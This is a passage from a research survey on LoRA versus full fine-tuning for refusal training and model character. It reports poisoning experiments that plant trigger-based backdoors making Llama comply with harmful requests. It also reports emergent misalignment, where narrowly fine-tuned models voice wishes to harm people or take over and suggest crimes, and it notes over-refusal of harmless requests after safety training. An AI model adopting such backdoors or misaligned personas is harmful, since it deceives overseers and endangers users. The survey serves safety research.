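The finding also held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

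A few hundred good documents may not be enough to instil a value in models of every size. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger used in poisoned documents, so more of it gives the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger. But stories about lying, greed and rebellious machines are common on the web, and a larger training set contains more of them. If the number of documents about honest AIs stayed fixed, the amount of contrary text would still grow, which is a reason to expect the share of documents about honest AIs to matter. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't test this, because most of the added clean data was harmless requests, and Souly and colleagues always kept the number of ordinary refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples.

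A backdoor also has to be narrow, so the researchers checked that the model behaved normally after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. A value has to apply without any cue, in situations that look nothing like the training documents, which is much harder to achieve. The dispatch models, for example, could recite their charter but did not reliably follow the clauses that nobody had demonstrated in fine-tuning.

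It isn't known whether these backdoors would survive ordinary post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger that made the model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect as training continued on clean text. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

The limited evidence about values suggests that the number of documents isn't decisive. In Tice's experiment, 500 million tokens at the end of training changed the base model more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout training did. But the late documents made up half of the text in that final stage, so their share and their timing changed together. Separating the two would mean repeating Souly's design with documents about good conduct, keeping their number fixed while the rest of the training set grows. Until someone does this, keeping the share constant is the more cautious choice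 for a developer training a larger model. It requires more documents, but it doesn't depend on values behaving like backdoors.

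## LoRA for refusal training

Teaching a model to refuse may take only a small change to its weights. Full fine-tuning allows a much larger change, and the unneeded part could damage the model's other skills. LoRA limits the size of the change. In capability training, this is mainly a way to save memory, but in refusal training it might also help protect those skills.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds a correction:

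W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. After training, the developer can add the correction to W, so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

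A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 correction to it has 8,192 (0.05% as many), and a rank-16 correction has 131,072. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

In a rank-1 correction, A measures how far the input points in one direction, and B adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that measurement. That could be enough for a rule such as "the more harmful the request looks, the more strongly lean towards refusing". A single rank-1 correction can't hold several independent rules, but a model has hundreds of matrices, and their corrections can work together.

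### What LoRA does to skills

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. After training on about 100,000 coding instructions, the fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7% of the test problems at its best. LoRA matched this at rank 256 but reached only 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. With billions of tokens of raw code, even rank 256 LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion.

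LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning. After training on coding instructions, the average score on tests of common sense and elementary science was 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the advantage nearly vanished at rank 256. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but that it can forget more if the learning rate is too high. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model still lost a substantial part of its earlier skill when trained with ordinary LoRA.

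Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives conditions under which LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The dataset must not contain more information than the adapter can store, and the adapter must cover all the layers, especially the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate puts one at a disadvantage. Under these conditions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, although it sometimes did worse with large batches. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1.

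### The information argument

Thinking Machines Lab expected the result for reinforcement learning because a reward carries so little information. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of an example tells the model something. In the kind of RL used here, the model writes thousands of tokens and learns only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. More formally, the update G is the product of a term that doesn't depend on the reward and a single number, the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the others in its group. Everything the update reveals about the reward function R must pass through that number:

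I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

The information an update gives about R is at most H, the entropy of the advantage. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so training provided at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights and can store about 6 million bits, at an estimated 2 bits per weight.

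Later measurements support the estimate. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize random tokens, which no model can predict without storing them. Rank-1 adapters on small Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight. When the same adapter learned three-digit addition to the same accuracy, it stored about three times as much information about the particular examples under supervised fine-tuning as under GRPO.

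In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised it only to 83%. In general, SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Refusal training usually uses supervised examples, so a developer can't justify a tiny adapter by pointing to RL and must instead estimate how much information the training tokens contain. Thinking Machines Lab estimates about one bit per token for ordinary text, as an upper limit on what a model would need to memorize it. At that rate, 1,000 refusals averaging 100 tokens each contain at most 100,000 bits, which a rank-1 adapter can hold many times over. The 41 million tokens of documents that taught Qwen2.5 the reasons behind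 a model spec would come to 41 million bits, about seven times that adapter's capacity. A small adapter might still learn values, since the model needs the principles and not the exact text, but the capacity estimate supports using one for value training much less strongly than for refusals.

Even with enough capacity, training still has to find a good solution. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard mathematics problems, with the same learning rate and schedule at every rank. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Larger batches didn't help, and at twice the batch size, rank 64 collapsed too.

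Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse with the same base model, but it chose the best learning rate for each setting. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of failure. Their result fits the claim that RL needs little capacity, since rank 1 did as well as any other rank, but it contradicts the common assumption that a higher rank can only help.

### The safety tax

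For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning score that safety training causes:

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), if this is positive

where J is reasoning performance, θ₀ the weights before safety training and θ the weights afterwards.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how refusal training affects reasoning in s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The model was fully fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a short fixed thought and a direct refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it was trained to reason. Training on refusals with longer written reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left 30.8% of answers harmful.

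The short refusals may be part of the problem, because they teach a model that normally thinks at length to stop almost at once. Xie and colleagues blame the mismatch between the safety examples and the model's usual way of writing. When they rewrote the direct refusals to resemble the model's output, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than after ordinary fine-tuning, and safety was maintained. The tax therefore depends on the data as well as on how many weights can change, so LoRA is only one way to reduce it.

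### Rank 1 on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that full fine-tuning changes far more than refusal requires. In a 14-billion-parameter model, they found that refusal training changed most weight matrices in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Other research suggested that refusals depend on only a few directions. If so, most of the change was unnecessary, and some of it might have caused the damage to reasoning.

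They tested this on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion weights) and one on Llama (8 billion). The training data was the set of direct refusals from Huang and colleagues. They fully fine-tuned one copy of each model for five passes through the data and trained another with rank-1 LoRA on its MLP layers for ten. They measured safety with 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and a second set covering 14 types of harm, using Llama Guard to judge the answers. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of coding problems, averaging over eight answers per question.

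Full fine-tuning and LoRA both made the models much safer. Full fine-tuning reduced their reasoning scores, whereas LoRA kept the scores close to the original models'. LoRA caused some small losses, for example in the 14-billion-parameter model's coding, but the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning improved slightly.

Raising the rank brought little benefit. On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning in mathematics, and the best or nearly the best in science. This differs sharply from the coding results of Biderman and colleagues, where low ranks lost much of the gain. An adapter on just one of the three matrices in each MLP block did about as well as an adapter on all three, and restricting the adapter to 16 middle layers reduced performance only slightly.

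The tests don't measure needless refusals, which are a particular risk here because the training data contained only harmful requests. Mathematics and coding problems don't sound alarming, so a model could keep its full score on them while refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The low tax that Xue and Mirzasoleiman report therefore applies only to reasoning, and helpfulness may have suffered more.

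### When a small correction spares the rest

To explain the result, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler model, a single matrix. The matrix has already learned a base task, which stands for reasoning, and must now learn a fine-tuning task, which stands for refusing. The two tasks use inputs that point in entirely different directions. Each fine-tuning input also contains a little noise in all the other directions, and the correct output does not depend on that noise.

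Full fine-tuning eventually trains the matrix to ignore the noise completely. But the base task depends on some of the same directions as the noise, so the matrix also stops responding to inputs that task needs. Its error on the base task rises to at least C, the error of a model that always outputs zero.

LoRA can change only r directions. Learning the new task reduces the error far more than suppressing a little noise does, so the adapter uses its directions on the task first. Any left over go towards suppressing noise, and these do the damage. If the fine-tuning task needs r_ft directions and r is at least that large, then

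base-task error ≤ C (r − r_ft) / D_base, plus a negligible term

D_base is the intrinsic dimension of the base task, roughly the number of directions its important content is spread across. Suppose refusing needs one direction and the developer chooses rank 8, leaving seven spare. If D_base is 100, the error is at most 7% of C. If D_base is 10, the bound rises to 70%, and the adapter could ruin the base task.

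If the rank r is too low, LoRA can't fully learn the fine-tuning task. The error on that task is at least C(1 − r/D_ft), where D_ft is the task's intrinsic dimension. If D_ft is 20, a rank-1 correction leaves at least 95% of the error. LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the skill to be preserved is complex.

This gives a precise reason why a finding about refusals might not hold for values. Declining harmful requests could plausibly depend on very few directions, while weighing honesty, loyalty and a person's welfare in an unfamiliar situation might depend on many. Nobody has measured either dimension in a form the formula can use. The model also assumes that the two tasks use separate inputs and that full fine-tuning runs until it has removed all the noise. Real refusal training stops after a few passes, so the theory shows how a tax could arise but doesn't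 predict its size.

### The boundary at instruction-tuned models

If LoRA works because reasoning is complex, it should protect a simpler skill less. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They gave it refusal training and measured its performance on three language-understanding tasks. LoRA lost its advantage and no longer gave a good balance of safety and usefulness.

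The result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one model that is much smaller than the three described next and was evaluated on different tests. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a clear advantage for LoRA on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. One version of full fine-tuning used only these examples, and another added 12,000 ordinary instructions to protect the models' skills. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, the hardest of three safety benchmarks for the LoRA models, and the share of mathematics problems solved.

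| Training | Qwen2.5: attacks | Qwen2.5: mathematics | Llama 3.1: attacks | Llama 3.1: mathematics | Mistral: attacks | Mistral: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 71.2% | 18.3% | 45.8% | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1% | 60.4% | 0.1% | 32.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3% | 61.4% | 15.3% | 42.0% | 29.4% | 14.4% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8% | 70.2% | 0.5% | 45.6% | 7.2% | 12.6% |

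Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly every attack but badly damaged the models. Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 54% to 9%, and Mou and colleagues noticed that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. LoRA had the best balance between safety and general ability without any ordinary instructions in its training data, although it let through more attacks than the strictest version of full fine-tuning. On the other two benchmarks, at most about 1.2% of attacks succeeded against the LoRA models.

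LoRA's advantage depended on the training method. With DPO instead of SFT, 29% of attacks on the Qwen model succeeded after LoRA, compared with 16% after full fine-tuning on the same safety data. Full fine-tuning also harmed Qwen's capabilities much less with DPO than with SFT, so LoRA had less damage to prevent. Rank had only a slight effect, but very low ranks tended to reduce capabilities more, the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman found.

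These results rule out a simple boundary between reasoning models and instruction-tuned ones. The 1.5-billion-weight model may have failed because of its size, its training data or the skills tested. Mathematics and coding may also be complex enough to benefit from LoRA in an ordinary chat model, which would fit the theory. Running both sets of tests on the same chat models at several sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

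Mou and colleagues offer their own explanation, which is that LoRA puts safety into directions the model hardly uses for anything else. They compared the main input directions of the original weights, V₀, with those of the safety correction, V_Δ. If

V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

the two sets are nearly at right angles and should interfere little. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This was true even though LoRA made larger changes to the weights in most layers.

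A low similarity is not strong evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. A comparison with adapters for finance and coding is better evidence, because those adapters overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared different updates with each other and found that helpful and harmful training changed much the same directions. The two findings are compatible, because a correction can avoid the directions that the original model relies on most without using directions reserved for safety.

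### Refusals that have to survive attack

Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks from their study and argue that resisting them usually takes more than fine-tuning. Their rank-1 result therefore covers plainly worded harmful requests. Resisting a determined attacker is harder, and a simple correction might be easy to get around because it is simple.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, built a defence against this weakness. They call ordinary refusal training "fail-open", because disabling a single internal signal can make a model comply. A fail-closed model would keep refusing if part of its safety mechanism failed. To train one, they find a direction in the model's internal activity that causes refusals, block it while the model processes harmful requests, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this up to ten times, blocking all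 the earlier directions each time. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the originals.

After this training, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time, averaged over five models and six attacks. Most of the models received full fine-tuning, but Coalson and Hong repeated the training with rank-128 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The adapters had about 5% as many weights as the models. Attack success and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions also answered more harmless requests, 97.2% versus 95.2% for Llama and 94.4% versus 86.1% for Gemma.

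This is good evidence that LoRA can teach robust refusals, but we can infer little from it about rank 1. The method deliberately spreads refusal over several directions, so it may need a higher rank than ordinary refusal training. Rank 128 caused no collapse here, which suggests that the failures Kazakov and Javat saw came from their RL setup and not from the rank alone. The results on harmless requests are probably somewhat too favorable, because 200 of the training prompts came from XSTest, which also supplied 50 of the test prompts.

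### Enough for which behaviour?

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models on a task closely related to refusal, labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. When each method had its own learning rate, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a statistical tie. Citing this result as proof that LoRA is enough for safety would be misleading, because the models only had to recognize harm, not decline to help with it.

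Good evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that LoRA is enough for refusal training. A rank-1 adapter can teach a reasoning model with 7 to 14 billion weights to decline plainly worded harmful requests while leaving most of its reasoning ability intact. LoRA can also make chat models of about the same size strongly resistant to known attacks, but the evidence for this comes from higher ranks, and LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning when used with DPO. The failure on the 1.5-billion-weight model is a reason to check small models separately.

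The case for using LoRA may be even stronger for refusals than for skills. LoRA saves memory, but at low rank it makes a model less accurate at skills such as coding. In refusal training, it may lose little safety and avoid much of the safety tax, which is the capability a model loses through safety training. But comparisons with full fine-tuning should include harmless requests that sound harmful. They should also test whether refusals survive further ordinary fine-tuning, since the main experiments stop when refusal training ends and an adapter that changes little might leave refusals easy to overwrite.

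None of these tests shows whether LoRA can give a model good values. Small adapters can change more than refusals, since LoRA fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can also produce emergent misalignment. A low rank is therefore unlikely to limit training to simple habits, but this doesn't show that a developer can use an equally small adapter to give a model the character they want.

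## LoRA and broad changes in character

Capability researchers usually judge LoRA by whether it learns the target task as well as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines Lab found that it often does when the dataset is small. But two models can learn a task equally well and still differ in ways the task score doesn't measure, including how they treat people. A developer who chooses a training method by that score also needs to know whether the method affects the model's character.

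### From insecure code to harmful advice

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes a broad change in character, offers a way to find out. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

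Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found a stronger effect from bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's internal activity. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This suggests that the model can already represent a generally bad character, and that narrow training can bring it out.

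How often a model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team reported a rate of about 20% for GPT-4o on eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the team picked these eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Same data, different character

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's insecure code twice, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Both runs used the same starting weights, examples, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. They then sampled 800 answers from each model to the eight questions, and an AI judge counted the answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

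Over four training runs per method on the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of the LoRA models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. On the base model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. Three of the four LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model gave rates between 2.9% and 5.5%, but the fourth gave 0.1%, the same as a model trained on secure code. No full fine-tuning run exceeded 0.75%. The difference between the methods remained when both used the same training software and learning rate (3.5% against 0.1%).

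The difference almost disappeared when the training data was openly harmful. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the instruction-tuned model in a separate training run.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Secure code | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Full fine-tuning does not always protect against emergent misalignment. A 7-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time.

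The tenfold gap on insecure code probably overstates the difference in character. After full fine-tuning, the model mostly answered the eight questions with code, which could not count as misaligned. In one run, only 87 of its 800 answers were coherent prose. One of those was misaligned, or about 1%, compared with 6% of the LoRA model's coherent prose. Full fine-tuning also fit the training data less well than LoRA did. When Drake and Eberstadt lowered its learning rate until the training loss matched LoRA's, 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, or about 3% of the 196 in coherent prose. The secure-code control had 2 misaligned answers, so the difference could be chance. The gap between the methods is smaller in this comparison, but there were too few prose answers to estimate it precisely.

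Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a closely related model specialized in code. The model gave 16 misaligned answers out of 400 after LoRA and 1 out of 160 after full fine-tuning, with one run of each method. They haven't compared the methods outside the Qwen2.5 family.

### A shortcut through a bad character

Drake and Eberstadt propose that learning which security flaws to add to which programs may require more change than a small adapter can easily make, so the adapter makes a smaller change, strengthening a general bad character that would write insecure code anyway. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow habit directly. They suggest that bad medical advice is already close to the bad character, so any method that learns the advice also brings out the character.

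This would explain why two methods can give similar results on one dataset and different results on another. It would also mean that a smaller update is not always safer. LoRA's limited capacity seems to protect a model's reasoning in refusal training, but here it might spread a narrow fault across the model's behaviour.

To test the account, the researchers looked for the bad character in the model's internal activity by taking the average difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Before fine-tuning, pushing the activity in the direction of this difference lowered the model's loss on insecure code, as expected if the bad character were a useful shortcut. After full fine-tuning, the same push made almost no difference, as expected if the model had learned the task another way. But the push also lowered the loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit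 was not specific to insecure code.

LoRA training on insecure code moved the model's activity towards the bad character, while full fine-tuning moved it away. The contrast was weaker on a second set of answers, where LoRA also moved the instruction-tuned model slightly away from the bad character, though less than full fine-tuning did. LoRA's weight changes were 3.7 times as concentrated on the original direction as expected by chance. The researchers had predicted, but did not find, a similar concentration on a direction they built independently by prompting the model to act evil.

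Two simpler explanations, how openly harmful the data was and how much the weights changed, didn't account for the result. Advice about extreme sports had the highest harm rating of four datasets, but full fine-tuning on it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers, compared with 21.7% for the less openly harmful medical advice. When Drake and Eberstadt penalized large weight changes during full fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment stayed near zero.

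Steering the model away from the bad character during training had opposite effects on the two kinds of data. In LoRA training on insecure code, blocking the direction for that character reduced misaligned answers to between 0.8% and 1.6%, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% for a random direction. In full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, pushing the model's activity away from the direction raised misaligned answers after training from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight model. Random pushes didn't raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt think the bad character was part of what the model was learning from the medical advice, so training compensated for the push by strengthening that character further.

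Other tests were inconclusive. Drake and Eberstadt tried to recover misalignment by keeping only the low-rank part of the full fine-tuning update. Misalignment rose slightly, but it also did so with secure code. They then added the bad-character direction back to the fully fine-tuned model. This had no effect, but it also had no effect on the model they had included to check that the test worked. Their measure of how close each dataset is to the bad character barely differed between medical advice and code. The account fits the main comparisons, but its central idea of "distance" is still mostly an interpretation.

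Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during LoRA training on insecure code, and found that on average the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point avoided the misalignment. This is another difficulty for the idea that the bad character is a shortcut to learning the task, since a shortcut should appear while the model is still learning. The two studies used different models and tests, so the result doesn't refute the shortcut account, but it suggests that the length of training matters as well as the capacity of the update.

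### Which rank is worst?

Cundy (2025), of the research group FAR.AI, had suggested a similar shortcut in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* He compared the model to a method actor, who becomes the character instead of learning each line. This led to the testable prediction that misalignment should be worst at intermediate adapter ranks, because an adapter with a very low rank should learn too little to change the model, and one with a very high rank should behave much like full fine-tuning.

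He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. Models trained at higher ranks always learned the task better. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, highest at about rank 50, and lower again beyond that.

The peak is weak evidence, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions produced most of the effect. One asked for the model's wish, and the other asked for a quick way to make money. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks. If those ranks behave like full fine-tuning, limited capacity alone shouldn't cause misalignment there. No full fine-tuning run tested that assumption, because the software could not split the model across several processors.

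In Drake and Eberstadt's main setting, by contrast, misalignment was highest at rank 1 (10.4%) and fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they cut the learning rate to about a third, the order reversed. Rank 64 produced 5.1% misaligned answers and rank 1 produced none, because the rank 1 adapter had not learned to write the code at all. At three times the original learning rate, rank 1 was again worse. They had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate, and now treat rank and learning rate together as a dose.

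Differences in the amount of training could reconcile the two studies. With too little training, the model learns neither the task nor the bad character. With more, it picks up the bad character, and with more still it learns the narrow task well enough that it no longer needs the bad character as a shortcut. Cundy's lowest ranks would then correspond to rank 1 at the low learning rate. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying rank and learning rate together over their full ranges. It may not apply to smaller models, since Drake and Eberstadt found little misalignment at any rank in models with 7 or 14 billion weights.

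When the training data is openly harmful, a tiny adapter is enough to misalign even a smaller model. Turner and colleagues (2025) did this with a single rank-1 adapter in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. They also produced emergent misalignment in models of up to that size through full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from a rank-1 version of the 14-billion-weight model and used it to make the original model misbehave. Removing that direction from other fine-tuned versions reduced their misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt, who review this work, agree that full fine-tuning can spread misalignment. They dispute any general rule on the basis of insecure code, which neither of the earlier teams had used to test full fine-tuning.

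### How much alignment research depends on LoRA

Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model required eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while LoRA ran on one desktop machine. Many university groups can afford only the desktop machine, so experiments on open models often use LoRA.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) bases part of its method for studying alignment on a finding about skills. The study used rank-32 LoRA to train all its deliberately misaligned models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion weights. It adapted all the main layers, citing a recommendation from Thinking Machines Lab. That recommendation is based on how well LoRA learns instructions and reasoning, not on whether it produces the same character as full fine-tuning.

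*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also relies on LoRA, using four models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA on models with 7 to 14 billion weights in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They found that misalignment spreads more easily between tasks of the same kind, such as giving advice, than between tasks on the same subject, such as medicine. A developer might use that finding to decide what to test after fine-tuning, but LoRA's limited capacity could partly explain it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, list their reliance on LoRA as a limitation and call for tests with full fine-tuning.

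The same concern applies to Canale's estimates of how alignment effort grows with model size. All of his corrections to the Qwen models used LoRA, and a developer who changes every weight of a production model might find a different exponent.

A defence can also be specific to one training method. Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation prompting, using a prompt that presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise. It reduced misaligned answers from about 5% to zero in each of their three LoRA runs. If it works by removing the shortcut, it could be much less useful when full fine-tuning doesn't involve that shortcut. For a company that adapts an open model with LoRA, though, these experiments are more relevant than a study of full fine-tuning.

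### Where the methods agree

LoRA and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced similarly high rates of misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B. Turner's team found emergent misalignment with both methods. Soligo and colleagues later produced it with full fine-tuning on harmful text in 14B Qwen and 12B Gemma models. For openly harmful data, then, LoRA experiments have been a fair guide to whether full fine-tuning will also cause broad misalignment.

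Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained two GPT models through OpenAI's service and two Qwen models with rank-32 LoRA, all on insecure code. On an alignment scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 and GPT-4o from 93 to 68. The Qwen model with 235 billion weights fell from 93 to 61, and the one with 397 billion fell from 89 to 54.

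Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's service as full-weight fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt point out that OpenAI's study of GPT-4o doesn't report whether training changed all the weights. If training did change them all, full fine-tuning can spread misalignment from insecure code, and the result on Qwen2.5-32B is specific to that model or its size. If it didn't, the GPT results are no evidence that LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same effect. Either way, the models and training services differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of LoRA.

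Small differences in the data can also look like differences in character. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with LoRA, alternating between bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then seemed to resist further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A study comparing training methods should therefore use exactly the same examples for each method, as Drake and Eberstadt did, and repeat the comparison on several datasets.

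### Installing good values

None of these studies compares LoRA with full fine-tuning as a way to instill good values. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on good medical advice with both methods, but they tested only for misaligned answers, which were at most 1% in both cases. A model could pass that test without becoming any more honest or considerate.

LoRA can shift a model's values to some extent. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to give low ratings to statements expressing one of ten human values, such as security or benevolence. They then asked the models to judge everyday conflicts described on Reddit. Training against most values moved the judgments in the expected direction. Training against conformity changed the ratings but moved the judgments slightly in the opposite direction in all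 three models.

The training made each model care less about a value, so the experiment doesn't show how well LoRA would instil one. The failure on conformity could also have come from the survey questions, which gave the models numbers to imitate but no reasons. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning on the same examples would help show whether the adapter was responsible. For good values, it would be more useful to train one model with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning on examples that include reasons, until they performed equally well in familiar situations, and then test both in unfamiliar ones.

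The shortcut account doesn't clearly predict whether LoRA or full fine-tuning would do better. If pretraining has also given the model a generally good character, a small adapter might strengthen that character and improve the model's conduct in many situations, while full fine-tuning might teach it only the narrow examples. But if good judgment requires weighing many considerations, the adapter might teach the model little more than a principled tone.

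## Layers and directions: whether safety sits in one place

If refusals depended on a small part of the network, a developer could freeze that part, fine-tune the rest for a customer and keep the refusals. Researchers use "localized" for at least four claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others, so a finding that safety is localized in certain layers may not mean this would work.

| Claim | Usual test | What a developer could do if it is true |
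|---|---|---|
| Information can be read from a layer | Train a simple classifier on the layer's activity | Monitor the model or screen its training data |
| Removing a part breaks the behaviour | Delete the part and test again | Find weak points that attackers might use |
| Training one part is enough | Freeze everything else and train | Train more cheaply |
| Changing a part leaves other abilities intact | Change the part and test unrelated skills | Repair or protect a behaviour without side effects |

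One of these claims can be true while another is false. In a car, for example, the driver can read the fuel level from a gauge that has no effect on the engine. Removing the battery stops the car, but it also turns off the lights.

A language model's layers run in sequence. Each one reads a running total called the residual stream and adds its own result to it. The activity after layer 20 therefore contains contributions from all the earlier layers, so finding information there doesn't mean that layer 20 produced it.

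### Reading a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model holds a fact helps to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring layers:

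tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, layers restored) − p(answer | noisy subject)

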